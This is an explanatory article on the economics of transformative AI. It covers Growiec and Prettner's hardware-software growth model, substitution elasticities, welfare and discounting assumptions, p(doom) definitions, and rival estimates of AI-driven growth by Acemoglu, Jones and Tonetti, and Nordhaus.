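# The economics of transformative AI: hardware, software and p(doom)

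## What do transformative AI, hardware, software and p(doom) mean in economics?

The economics of transformative AI examines what would happen to production, incomes and human welfare if machines could do most or all of the work that people do now. It developed from growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why output per person rises and how fast it can keep rising. Growth theorists already had models of automation in which machines take over one task after another. In the newer work, machines also take over thinking, including research and management. Some of it also includes a probability that the technology kills everyone or permanently takes away people's control of their future. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe one camp that expects explosive growth, another that expects catastrophe, and a middle group, many of them economists, who think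 both exaggerate.

### Transformative AI

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. AI would qualify if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of its wages, in 2016. AI-centred surveillance or weapons could count too, if they drove the transition themselves. Karnofsky meant the term to be wider than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual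 task a person can, so it includes systems that could transform the world through a few fields even if they were useless in the rest.

Growiec and Prettner set a much higher bar than Karnofsky by requiring that transformative AI let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people, so that deploying it could fully automate human labour. They quote Karnofsky's definition next to their own as though the two were equivalent, but an AI that designed drugs and batteries at ten times today's pace, while people still ran the factories and nursed the sick, could meet Karnofsky's definition and not theirs. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* criticises, in its abstract, the even looser use of the term by some for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. The strict definition matters most for growth models, because a few tasks that still need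 a person can hold back everything else.

### Inputs and bottlenecks

A production function is a rule that gives how much output certain amounts of inputs, such as machines and hours of work, will produce. Economists call machines, buildings and computers capital.

How much a shortage of one input reduces output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when the inputs' relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is below 1, the inputs are complements and the scarcer one limits output; if it is above 1, they are substitutes and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. A standard formula for output Y from machines K and labour L is Y = (½K^r + ½L^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity (an elasticity of exactly 1 is the limiting case). In the table, labour stays at one unit while the number of machines increases.

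| Machines | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 1.9998 | 100 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output never exceeds 2, however many machines are added. With an elasticity of 1, output keeps rising, but each additional machine contributes less, and eventually all of the economy's saving goes to replacing worn-out machines. With an elasticity of 2, output per machine never falls below a quarter of a unit. If people save enough of that output to more than replace the machines that wear out, both the stock of machines and output can grow forever.

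Growiec and Prettner rely on this result. In models of this type with an elasticity of 1 or less, long-run growth needs technology that makes labour more productive. Accumulating capital can be enough to sustain growth if the elasticity is above 1, though the threshold may be somewhat higher depending on the other parameters.

Capital, unlike labour, can also grow relative to the population. An economy can invest part of each year's output in machines and go from two machines per person to twenty and then two hundred. The number of brains per person stays at one however much the population grows, and schooling improves a brain without adding another. If a computer can do the thinking, though, the capacity for thought per person can grow as fast as the stock of computers, and the code that does the thinking can be copied onto each new machine at no cost.

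### Two senses of "software"

Growiec and Prettner divide inputs into hardware and software rather than the usual capital and labour. Hardware is everything that performs physical action: machines, robots, computers and human muscle. Software is everything that supplies the instructions, including both human thought and digital code. A bricklayer's arms are hardware, and her judgement about where to lay the next brick is software. The two are complements, so more of one adds little output without more of the other.

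People who build AI use the word "software" differently. At an AI company, software means algorithms and training methods, as opposed to chips, and "software progress" usually means higher algorithmic efficiency, or more performance from the same computing power (compute). In Growiec and Prettner's model, digital software depends on that efficiency but also scales with the general level of technology and the volume of compute. A firm that doubles its chips and runs its old code on all of them has therefore doubled its digital software in the economists' sense, even though its software in the engineers' sense is unchanged. The claim that software is the bottleneck can likewise mean either that the economy is short of thinking, including human thinking, or that AI laboratories are short of good ideas for algorithms.

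### What extra consumption is worth

Output matters to these models because people consume it, and a utility function converts consumption into welfare. The usual choice is a function with constant relative risk aversion, u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ). Growiec and Prettner measure C in multiples of bare subsistence, so that utility is zero at C = 1, which is also the value they give to being dead. The coefficient θ governs how fast additional consumption loses its value. When θ is exactly 1 the formula becomes the logarithm of C. Their four settings of θ give these utilities (compare down the columns; the scales differ across them):

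| Consumption | θ = 0.7 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 4.6 | 1.80 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 23.1 | 6.9 | 1.94 | 0.999 |
| Upper limit | none | none | 2 | 1 |

Utility has an upper limit when θ exceeds 1, because the exponent 1 − θ is then negative. As consumption grows, C^(1−θ) shrinks towards zero and utility approaches 1/(θ − 1). At θ = 2 the limit is 1, and someone living at ten times subsistence already has a utility of 0.9. Unlimited wealth would add only 0.1, while death would take away 0.9. When θ is 1 or below, utility has no upper limit, and a large enough boom can outweigh almost any risk.

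"Relative" refers to gambles over a proportion of what a person has. Rich and poor people have the same attitude to such gambles. For example, a person might be offered a coin toss in which tails halves her consumption. With θ = 1, she accepts if heads more than doubles it. With θ = 2, she refuses however large the prize for heads is.

Growiec and Prettner prefer coefficients above 1, in line with most estimates from individual behaviour. But those estimates come from ordinary choices, such as how people spread their spending over time, and the formula uses the same number to represent humanity's attitude to its own extinction. They concede that the link is not obvious, call this "uncharted territory" and ask for caution. The concession matters because the results depend heavily on whether the coefficient is above or below 1.

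Welfare t years from now gets the weight e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. Growiec and Prettner try rates from 0.2% to 5% a year. Welfare fifty years ahead keeps about 90% of its weight at 0.2% and 8% at 5%. A constant level of welfare lasting forever adds up to 1/ρ years of present welfare, or 500 years at 0.2% and 20 at 5%. At a rate of zero the sum is infinite, so a boom that ends in extinction can never compensate for losing it.

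The rate ρ can reflect several things, including impatience, short-sightedness and fear of death. It can also include population growth, if the planner cares about the number of people as well as how well each one lives. An interest rate discounts money, whereas ρ discounts welfare, after the utility function has already accounted for a dollar mattering less to someone rich. *Time and Life*, a textbook chapter, shows that at a 3% interest rate, $10,000 due in fifty years is worth about $2,300 today.

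### The price of a small risk of death

To weigh consumption against survival, economists borrow a measure from government called the value of a statistical life. Agencies estimate it by taking what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death and scaling it up. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions* gives the example of 10,000 people who each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying and would each pay $900 to remove that risk. On average one of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is the $9 million they would together pay to prevent that death.

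*Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions for Environmental Policy* (2010), a white paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covers both kinds of underlying evidence. Surveys ask people what they would pay, and wage studies estimate how much extra employers have to offer for dangerous jobs. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, objects that the wage studies tend to cover male-dominated blue-collar work. This is a fair complaint, because agencies apply the resulting number to everyone. EPA (2024) says in its guidelines that an ideal figure would fit the population affected and the type of risk, but that time and resources make this difficult if not impossible, so analysts draw on existing estimates.

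The results are around $10 million. The US Department of Transportation, which updates its figure for prices and real incomes, raised it from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025, so $10 million is now on the low side. Jones (2025) uses $10 million in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Average consumption per person in the United States was about $56,000 in 2023, so at $10 million an average American's remaining life is worth roughly 180 years of consumption. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

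This stretches the concept, because the value of a statistical life describes small changes in risk, and a 1% risk is a hundred times the size of the one in the worked example. Payments can't keep rising in proportion to the risk, since people can't pay more than they own. On the other hand, Growiec and Prettner think humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than its members are to risk their own deaths, because births can make up for the loss of individuals but not the loss of everyone. Wage data can't settle how large either correction should be, because no job pays a premium for the risk of human extinction.

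### p(doom)

P(doom) is the probability of that end, or of something nearly as bad. The "p" stands for probability. The first known use seems to be a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, an online forum devoted to rationality. Tyler was discussing predictions of the end of the world in general, and he asked sceptically why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). The term stayed within that community and among AI researchers until 2023, when the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and warnings from prominent scientists brought it into the newspapers.

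P(doom) now usually means someone's probability that AI causes human extinction or permanent disempowerment, a state in which people survive but can never regain control of their future. A p(doom) figure is ambiguous unless the forecaster specifies the event, the time horizon and any condition. For example, a forecaster might give transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of causing disempowerment or extinction, with extinction making up half of that 20%. If she reports a p(doom) of 10%, she could mean the probability of extinction given that transformative AI arrives, or the unconditional probability of either catastrophe by 2100. Her unconditional probability of extinction by 2100 is 5%. If she thinks transformative AI has only a 10% chance of arriving by 2035, her probability of either catastrophe from AI built by then is about 2%.

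People often use p(doom) to mean different things. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several meanings: death within five to ten years, death within 80 to 200 years, death shortly after AGI and death shortly after superintelligence. Growiec and Prettner note that the term typically refers to extinction within the 21st century, but their own formula for p(doom) also counts permanent disempowerment. Jones's baseline of 1% is narrower. It is the one-time risk of extinction over the next decade or so if nobody spends anything on reducing it, so a published p(doom) that already assumes some safety work is the wrong input for his model.

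### Accepting risk and paying to reduce it

The models combine these pieces from the viewpoint of a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone to maximize total welfare. One question is how much risk the planner should accept. In a 2024 paper, Jones considered whether to go ahead with AI at all if it would raise growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time chance of killing everyone, and asked how large a chance would be worth taking.

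In his 2025 paper, he assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk the planner would tolerate and how much the planner would pay to eliminate it. This willingness to pay is the most that eliminating the risk would be worth, and the right amount to spend can be far smaller. If eliminating a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, but no available research or regulation reduces that risk, the best budget is zero.

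## How does the hardware–software model explain economic growth?

*The Hardware-Software Model* (Growiec, 2019) introduced the division into hardware and software that Growiec and Prettner use. *Hardware and Software* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2024) developed the idea further and applied it to American data. The argument starts from physics. Producing anything takes physical action, which uses energy, and instructions, because the right action doesn't happen by chance. To make bread, for example, a bakery needs ovens, flour and strong arms, but it also needs a recipe, whether a baker knows it or a machine is programmed with it.

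In symbols:

Y = F(X, S), where X = F₁(K, L) and S = F₂(H, Ψ)

Y is output, X is hardware and S is software. The production function F combines hardware and software, and it equals zero if either is zero. F₁ and F₂ add up what people and machines contribute to hardware and software, respectively.

| Symbol | Input | What determines its size |
|---|---|---|
| L | Human physical labour | Number of workers N × physical work per worker ζ |
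| K | Physical capital, computers included | Past investment, less wear |
| H | Human cognitive work | Technology A × average skill h × number of workers N |
| Ψ | Digital software | Technology A × algorithmic efficiency ψ × compute χK, where χ is the share of computers in physical capital |

L and H depend on the number of workers, while K and Ψ can grow without more workers. Greater skill can't compensate for a lack of workers for long, because people can't redesign their brains and their schooling is lost when they die.

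Technology appears only on the software side. Growiec and colleagues think of A as a library of instructions that people and computers can both use. They argue that physical work varies only in quantity, not quality. A new lorry that carries twice the load on the same fuel therefore counts as more capital, while a better route for the old lorry counts as better software. Their reason is that thermodynamics sets a minimum for the energy any process needs, including computation, so energy efficiency can't improve forever. If hardware could also improve without limit, the same equations could produce growth that keeps accelerating.

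### Complements between, substitutes within

Energy can't stand in for information, so Growiec and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software below 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the production function is

Y = 1 / (½/X + ½/S)

Suppose a workshop starts with X = S = 1 and makes one unit of output. If it doubles its machines but keeps the same designs and planning, output rises by one third, to 1/(¼ + ½). As the number of machines grows without limit, the hardware term falls toward zero and output approaches 2. Doubling both hardware and software also raises output to 2 and costs far less. Because the formula is symmetrical, improving designs and planning without limit while keeping the original machines would also at most double output.

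Some substitution is still possible, so the elasticity is above zero. A delivery firm with a bad route planner can deliver all its parcels by running more vans, and a firm with a good planner needs fewer.

Within hardware, people and machines are substitutes, since a forklift can move the same crates to the same place as four porters. Within software, instructions from a brain and instructions from a chip are also substitutes. In the simplest version of the model, the contributions add up, so hardware is X = L + K, where L is human physical labor and K is machines, and software is S = H + Ψ, where H is human cognitive work and Ψ is the instructions supplied by computers.

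Human and digital work can fail to simply add up across a whole economy even if they do in every single step of the work. If a program can draft a contract but only a person can approve it, more drafting programs don't produce more approved contracts, so human and digital work are complements in the task as a whole. Growiec and colleagues therefore let the elasticity of substitution within software be below 1 as long as some essential step needs a person, and above 1 once none does. Their forecast of much faster growth under full automation depends on the elasticity rising above 1.

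### Older growth models inside this one

The hardware–software model gives output as Y = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK)), and setting some terms to zero produces economists' older models. If machines do all the physical work (ζ = 0) and there are no computers (χ = 0), the formula becomes Y = F(K, AhN). This is the textbook model with capital and labour, except that "labour" here means human thought, and output per worker grows in the long run at the same rate as technology.

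If there are no computers but people still do some physical work, the formula becomes Y = F(ζN + K, AhN). Machines then substitute for physical work and complement skill. Economists had already used a similar model to explain why new equipment can raise the pay of skilled workers relative to unskilled ones.

The hardware–software model is less closely connected to models of task automation, in which machines take over a list of tasks one at a time, because setting a single parameter to zero does not produce them. Growiec and colleagues treat their production function as a summary of such a list, in which human thought becomes easier to replace with code as fewer tasks still need a person. The task-based literature usually assumes that some tasks stay human, which corresponds to treating human thought and code as complements within software.

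The hardware–software model contains the other growth models as special cases, so it can fit any data they fit. Its success with the industrial era is therefore no reason to prefer it to them. Its extra terms are justified only if they help explain growth in the period when computers matter.

### Muscle first, then thought

Growiec and colleagues read economic history as a series of shortages. Before about 1800, people worked with their own muscles on a nearly fixed amount of land. Hardware per person couldn't grow, so more knowledge couldn't raise output per person above a fixed ceiling, like the limit of 2 in the workshop. Steam engines, and later oil and electricity, removed this ceiling by giving machines their own source of energy. The number of machines per worker then grew until instructions became the scarce input.

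The scarcer of two complements earns a growing share of income. In a farming economy, that share goes to landowners and people who do physical work. Early industrialization shifted income towards the owners of machines. Once machines were plentiful, income shifted towards people who could think and plan, which raised the return to schooling. *Hardware, Software, and the Future of Economic Growth* (Growiec, 2025) extends this sequence to the digital era, in which income goes first to the owners of digital software and then, once software is abundant, to the owners of computers and robots.

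Growiec and colleagues use "mechanization" for the replacement of muscle by machines and "automation" for the replacement of thought by code, which they date from about 1980. The distinction matters because people often take reassurance from the new jobs that appeared after the Industrial Revolution destroyed old ones. Many of those new jobs involved cognitive work, which machines couldn't do at the time. If computers take over thinking as well, the model has no third kind of work for people to move into.

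Writers on the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" put steam, electricity, computers and AI in one numbered series. Growiec (2023) objects in *Industry 4.0?* that this mixes up technologies of physical action with technologies of information, which behave differently because any number of people can use the same information at once. He places computers and AI in a separate Digital Revolution, with AI as its second wave, much as electricity and the combustion engine were the second wave of the Industrial Revolution.

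Growiec (2022), in *Accelerating Growth in the Past*, extends the scheme to all of human history with five revolutions. The agricultural and industrial revolutions expanded the use of energy, while the cognitive, scientific and digital revolutions expanded learning. He argues that growth sped up by orders of magnitude after each, though he grants that eras overlap and feed back into one another, as when farming was mechanized. This is a useful way to organize the past, but it's weak evidence about the future. The model takes every revolution as given and explains only the trends that follow it, so it can't be used to predict when or whether another will come.

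### American growth from 1968 to 2019

To test the model on data, Growiec and colleagues had to construct the four inputs themselves. Statistical offices don't record how much of each job is manual and how much is cognitive. The researchers used O*NET, a US database that describes nearly 1,000 occupations, and averaged the importance of seven manual features in each job, including controlling machines, repetitive motions and manual dexterity. They used this average as the job's manual share and counted the rest as cognitive. They then multiplied these shares by hours worked from the government's monthly labour force survey. On this measure, cognitive work made up 64% of labour in 2019, six percentage points more than in 1968.

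Capital was harder to measure. They counted all investment in structures as hardware and all investment in intellectual property as software. For 25 types of equipment, they looked at who uses each one and assumed that equipment in manual jobs is mostly hardware and equipment in cognitive jobs is mostly software. They built up capital stocks from yearly investment, writing off 2.6% a year for structures and 31.5% for computers. Technology, A, can't be observed, so they assumed it grew by 1.5% every year and multiplied both H and Ψ by A.

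Growth accounting multiplies each input's growth rate by its weight in the fitted production function. For example, physical capital grew by 2.8% a year and had a weight of about 0.23, so it contributed 0.64 percentage points. The table also includes a version that separates the assumed technology from H and Ψ, using the same weights. Another version uses a different measure of how jobs changed.

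| Percentage points of yearly GDP growth | Input growth per year | Main estimate | Technology listed separately | Tasks within jobs change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cognitive work, H | 2.8% | 1.13 | 0.52 | 1.14 |
| Digital software, Ψ | 4.8% | 0.75 | 0.52 | 1.28 |
| Physical capital, K | 2.8% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Human physical labour, L | 0.8% | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Technology, A | 1.5% (assumed) | in H and Ψ | 0.84 | in H and Ψ |
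| Unexplained | | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Total | | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.71 |

Growiec and colleagues conclude that human capital contributed most to growth, followed by digital software. But this ranking depends on whether technology is counted as part of these two factors or separately. Technology is assumed to grow 1.5% a year, and cognitive work has a weight of about 0.40, so technology supplies about 0.6 of the 1.13 percentage points attributed to cognitive work. When technology is counted separately, it contributes most, followed by physical capital, and both rank ahead of human capital and software. Including technology (A) in human cognitive work (H) and digital software (Ψ) is legitimate because the theory defines them that way. However, the main estimate is too large if "human capital" is taken to mean schooling and experience.

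Growiec and colleagues chose the parameters, including technology growth, to make the model roughly reproduce average GDP growth, so the tiny unexplained part is not evidence of a good fit.

They also report that software as a whole grew by 3.5% a year and hardware by 1.8%. The assumption about technology accounts for 1.5 points of that 1.7-point gap. Based only on what they measured, which was hours and investment, software and hardware grew at nearly the same pace.

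The last column of the table shows the results of relaxing another assumption, that the mix of tasks within each occupation stayed constant. The O*NET scores describe jobs at a single date, so the main estimate treats a secretary in 1968 as doing the same mix of tasks as one in 2019. Growiec and colleagues took data on how tasks within occupations had changed in West Germany since the 1970s, extended the trends linearly and applied them to the United States. The cognitive share of labour then rises by 29 points over the period instead of six, and the software share of capital by 34 instead of five. Digital software becomes the largest contributor to growth, and the contribution of physical labour becomes slightly negative.

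Growiec and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound because the German trends have no natural stopping point when extended this way. In this version, software grows by 3.9% a year and hardware by 0.7%, and assumed technology, now at 0.7% a year, explains only a small part of the gap. So software may well have outgrown hardware, but the evidence for this comes from the German adjustment. The American data aren't enough to determine whether digital software added 0.75 or 1.28 percentage points a year to American growth, because the answer depends on job descriptions.

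### What the series for digital software measures

By the main estimate, digital software rose from 43% of American capital in 1968 to 48% in 2019. Yet Growiec and colleagues date the start of the Digital Revolution to 1980, and their theory implies almost no digital software in 1968.

The classification rules explain much of this. Intellectual property in the US national accounts includes research spending and films as well as computer programs, and all of it counts here as digital software. Equipment is classified by its user's job, so a photocopier in a law firm can count as mostly software. Growiec and colleagues call this rule tentative. When they based it only on the most manual and most cognitive occupations, the software share fell but its trend hardly changed, except in the smallest and noisiest sample. That check doesn't test the inclusion of research spending and films, which stay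 in the total whichever occupations the rule uses.

There is a larger gap between the data and the equation Ψ = AψχK, in which digital software grows in proportion to compute. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's general-purpose computing capacity has grown by 58% a year since the 1980s, while their series for digital software grows by 4.8%. The two figures cover different places and years, and the 4.8% comes from investment at constant prices, so nobody should expect them to match. But the series contains no direct measure of compute, so the American data don't test the link between compute and digital software, on which the forecasts of growth under full automation depend.

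### One stock of capital for cranes and chips

Physical capital, K, includes both mechanical machines and computers. Compute enters the model twice, once in full as hardware and again as what digital software runs on. A billion dollars of chips therefore adds as much to an economy's capacity for physical action as a billion dollars of cranes, even though chips do no physical work. According to the equation, an economy that put all its new investment into data centres would also get steadily better at digging and carrying.

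Using a single capital stock K does little harm if computers keep a constant share of capital, since other equipment, such as cranes, then grows in proportion to computers. Growiec and colleagues assume that the share stabilizes in the long run, and Growiec's 2023 paper also fixes the fractions of capital that go to hardware and to software. But the share changes during a rush of investment into AI, and a single K can then hide a shortage of robots or machine tools. Growiec and Prettner keep the single stock in their model of catastrophe. They also assume that there will be enough energy and other equipment complementary to compute, on the grounds that enough investment can resolve or get around some of the physical constraints.

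### The assumed elasticities

Growiec and colleagues chose seven parameters to roughly match three averages: GDP growth, labour's share of income and the hourly pay premium for cognitive work, which is about 10%. They didn't estimate the elasticities from fluctuations in the data, but they ruled out values that made labour's share or the pay premium swing implausibly. Many other combinations would presumably meet the same criteria. They settled on an elasticity of 0.83 between hardware and software, perfect substitution between machines and muscle, and an elasticity of 0.36 between human thought and digital software.

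At an elasticity of 0.83, the bottleneck is much weaker than in the workshop. With the weights Growiec and colleagues use, doubling hardware alone raises output by 34%, about the same as before, but a hundredfold increase multiplies output by 4.7, and the ceiling is 18 times the starting level. The opposite case, unlimited software on fixed hardware, matters more for AI and could multiply output by about 61. Growiec and colleagues note that the usual estimate of the elasticity between capital and labour is lower, around 0.6. If that value applied to hardware and software, the same weights would limit the gain from unlimited software to a factor of only 3.4. The gap between 0.6 and 0.83 looks small relative to the uncertainty in the data, but it determines whether abundant software could make the economy a few times larger or dozens of times larger before hardware ran short.

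The value of 0.36 fits badly with Growiec and colleagues' account of the digital era, in which digital software takes a growing share of income from human thought. When two inputs are complements, the one that grows faster loses income share, and digital software grew two percentage points a year faster than cognitive work. At those average growth rates, the fitted formula implies that digital software's share of the income going to software fell from about a half in 1968 to about a seventh in 2019. They accept that more compute and better AI raise labour's share of income as long as automation is partial. Yet the fall in labour's share since the 1980s is one of the trends they want the model to explain.

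Aum and Shin (2024), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, used data on Korean firms and establishments to estimate an elasticity of 0.6 between equipment and labour and 1.6 between software and labour. They attribute two thirds of the fall in labour's share between 1990 and 2018 to the rise of software. The equipment figure need not conflict with the hardware–software model, because their "labour" includes both physical and mental work, and the model treats mental work as a complement to machines. The software figure is harder to reconcile with 0.36.

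Growiec and colleagues could reply that the two elasticities measure different things. A firm that buys accounting software may replace clerks with it quite easily, while the economy as a whole may still need people for other essential tasks that no program can do. Both elasticities could then be right, one for the tasks that software already handles and the other for all tasks. If so, firms' past software purchases are weak evidence of when all tasks will be automatable, because that depends on the tasks for which there was no software to buy.

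## Would growth accelerate if AI could do all cognitive work?

In the hardware–software model, human thought limits output as long as any essential step still needs a person, and lasting growth has to come from technology that makes people more productive. Once AI can do every essential step, the economy can keep growing just by building more machines.

### Growth while some thinking still needs people

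Under partial automation, the bottleneck applies twice. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, with equal weights, both between human and digital thought and between hardware and software. Growiec and Prettner leave out human muscle at this stage, so hardware is just K:

S = 1 / (½/H + ½/Ψ) and Y = 1 / (½/K + ½/S)

If digital software Ψ grows without limit, S approaches 2H. If machines also multiply without limit, output Y approaches 2S, or 4H. Output per worker is therefore limited to four times technology times skill. Since skill is limited, output per worker can grow no faster than technology in the long run.

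Better AI can still make people much richer in this regime if the economy starts far below the ceiling, but the extra growth ends as the economy nears it. Growiec and Prettner use historical data to set growth without AI takeover at 1.75% a year. They think it could be lower because populations are ageing and research is getting less productive.

### Growth when machines can do all of it

With full automation, human and digital thought simply add up, so S = H + Ψ. Only Ψ grows with the stock of computers, so after enough investment H hardly matters and S is close to AψχK. Output becomes

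Y ≈ K / (½ + ½/(Aψχ))

Doubling the machines now also doubles the software, so output doubles. Economists call this an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital.

Better software still raises output, but only up to a limit. Raising Aψχ from 1 towards infinity takes output from K towards 2K. Hardware then becomes the bottleneck, and growth depends on how fast people build more of it. That growth is steady unless the hardware also keeps improving.

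Growiec and Prettner write that growth can accelerate tenfold or more only if production or research is fully automated. In the scenarios that Growiec tabulated in 2025, the distinction between full and partial automation is less sharp. If researchers use machines and new ideas build on old ones, technology can outgrow capital even under partial automation. Technology then makes human thought so productive that hardware still becomes the bottleneck, and growth follows the same formula as under full automation. That formula also holds with no automation, so it can't by itself imply growth far above today's.

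### Could growth reach 20–30% a year?

Growiec and Prettner expect growth under full automation to rise towards the pace at which compute accumulates. They put that pace at 20–30% a year, based on Moore's Law, the long-running trend of rapid improvement in computer chips. Growiec and colleagues mention doubling times of two to three years, which would be 26–41% a year.

In an AK model, the growth rate is

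growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

The table puts round figures for saving and capital into this formula. Growiec and Prettner don't do this, so the results are simple arithmetic, not estimates from their paper. In the first row, people save a quarter of output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and a year's output is worth a third of the capital stock.

| Saving rate | Output per unit of capital | Depreciation | Growth per year |
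|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 100% | 0.33 | 5% | 28% |
| 25% | 1.0 | 5% | 20% |
| 25% | 1.4 | 5% | 30% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 31.5% | −23% |
| 25% | 2.46 | 31.5% | 30% |

Full automation alone leaves growth at about 3%. Extra saving couldn't raise it to 30%, even if the economy consumed nothing. The last two rows use the depreciation rate that Growiec and colleagues apply to computers. If most capital wore out or went out of date that fast, today's saving wouldn't maintain the capital stock.

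So output per unit of capital has to rise about fourfold, from 0.33 to 1.4. A factory that now takes three years to produce its own value would have to do it in under nine months. Abundant software could in principle achieve this by getting more output from each machine. Growiec and colleagues fitted the weights and an elasticity of 0.83 to American data. With those values, and with human muscle negligible beside machines, software would have to become about a hundred times more abundant relative to hardware. This would take 300 years at the 1.5% a year they assume for technology, though better algorithms could make it happen much sooner. If the elasticity is 0.6, even unlimited software would raise growth to only about 11%.

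Machines could also become cheaper, so the same saving buys more of them. This is a large part of what Moore's Law describes, and it's why compute could grow so fast for decades in economies that grew by 2–3%. But in Growiec and Prettner's equations, a unit of saved output always buys one unit of capital. They take the 20–30% figure from the history of chips, and the equations include no mechanism that would make cranes, power stations and robots cheaper at the same pace. If these did become cheaper that fast, and the trend continued, growth would keep rising rather than settle at 30%.

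Growiec and Prettner allow for a range of 5% to 40% in their simulations. Full automation could lead to growth of 20–30%, but only if machines also become cheaper or more productive.

### What economists expect from AI in the next decade

Some of the best-known sceptical estimates cover only what AI will add to the economy over the next ten years or so. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a small fall in the cost of some tasks raises the economy's productivity by those tasks' share of the economy times the average cost saving. According to MIT Sloan, Acemoglu expects AI to do only about 5% of tasks profitably within ten years. He concludes that total factor productivity, or output for given amounts of labour and capital, will rise by at most 0.66% over the decade, which implies an average saving of about 13% on the affected tasks. His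 estimate for GDP is somewhat higher, at 1.1–1.6% over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

He also said his productivity figure might be too high because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, according to an earlier abstract quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024). Later gains would have to come from tasks where the right decision depends on context and there is no objective measure of success to learn from.

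Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects similarly modest gains, with AI making GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. In its projection, growth returns almost to its old trend once adoption levels off.

These estimates depend heavily on their inputs. In a reply to Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth, compared with his estimate of less than 0.1 (cited in Jones and Tonetti 2026, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*). More importantly, Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes. Acemoglu assumes that AI will take over few tasks, so his result can't be used to predict what would happen if it took over all of them.

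### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti consider extreme automation. In their model, production needs a fixed set of tasks, and firms use a person or a machine for each one, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. Every task is a potential weak link, because a shortage of any one limits total output.

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP. With σ as the elasticity, output is multiplied by

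(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software in the everyday sense makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 1%. Jones and Tonetti assume that all cognitive labour accounts for a third of GDP, or half of what workers earn. Infinite productivity at that labour would raise output by only 18%. The gain would be 50% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, and 238% if it were 0.75.

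The 18% gain also depends on everyone who used to do cognitive work staying idle. If they all moved to the remaining jobs and doubled the labour there, the gain would be about 48% under the same production function. This is still a one-time gain, and it's tiny compared with what Growiec and Prettner expect from automating cognitive work.

Much of the disagreement comes from how cognitive work is defined. Growiec and Prettner include an electrician's knowledge of where to put the wires. If AI can do all cognitive work in this sense, it can also direct a robot that rewires an old house, so no work needs a person. In Jones and Tonetti's example, cognitive work is what someone could do remotely with a computer, so the electrician still does the rewiring. Growiec and Prettner's result therefore requires capable robots, while an AI that could replace every office worker but not run such robots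 would give something like Jones and Tonetti's result.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might unfold when automation and new ideas each lead to more of the other. If machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If all machines improve like those in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work.

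These numbers are preliminary. Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show growth reaching 13% in the fast scenario. The historical estimates behind these numbers are also fragile. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a method they call heroic. When they halve the measured automation rate, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

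### Would there be early signs?

William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for evidence that explosive growth was approaching. If machines were becoming good substitutes for people, capital's share of income should rise, the capital stock should grow faster than output, and productivity growth should pick up. He found that most of these signs were missing and concluded that a singularity wasn't near.

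The evidence is mixed. Capital's share of income in Jones and Tonetti's data was 33% in both 1975 and 2000 but 42% in 2023, the kind of rise Nordhaus looked for as a sign of accelerating growth. But Jones points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, even as electricity, engines and the internet arrived. Income from computers is still only a few percent of GDP, because their prices have fallen about as fast as their use has spread. If computing were a good substitute for everything else, cheaper computing should have raised that share.

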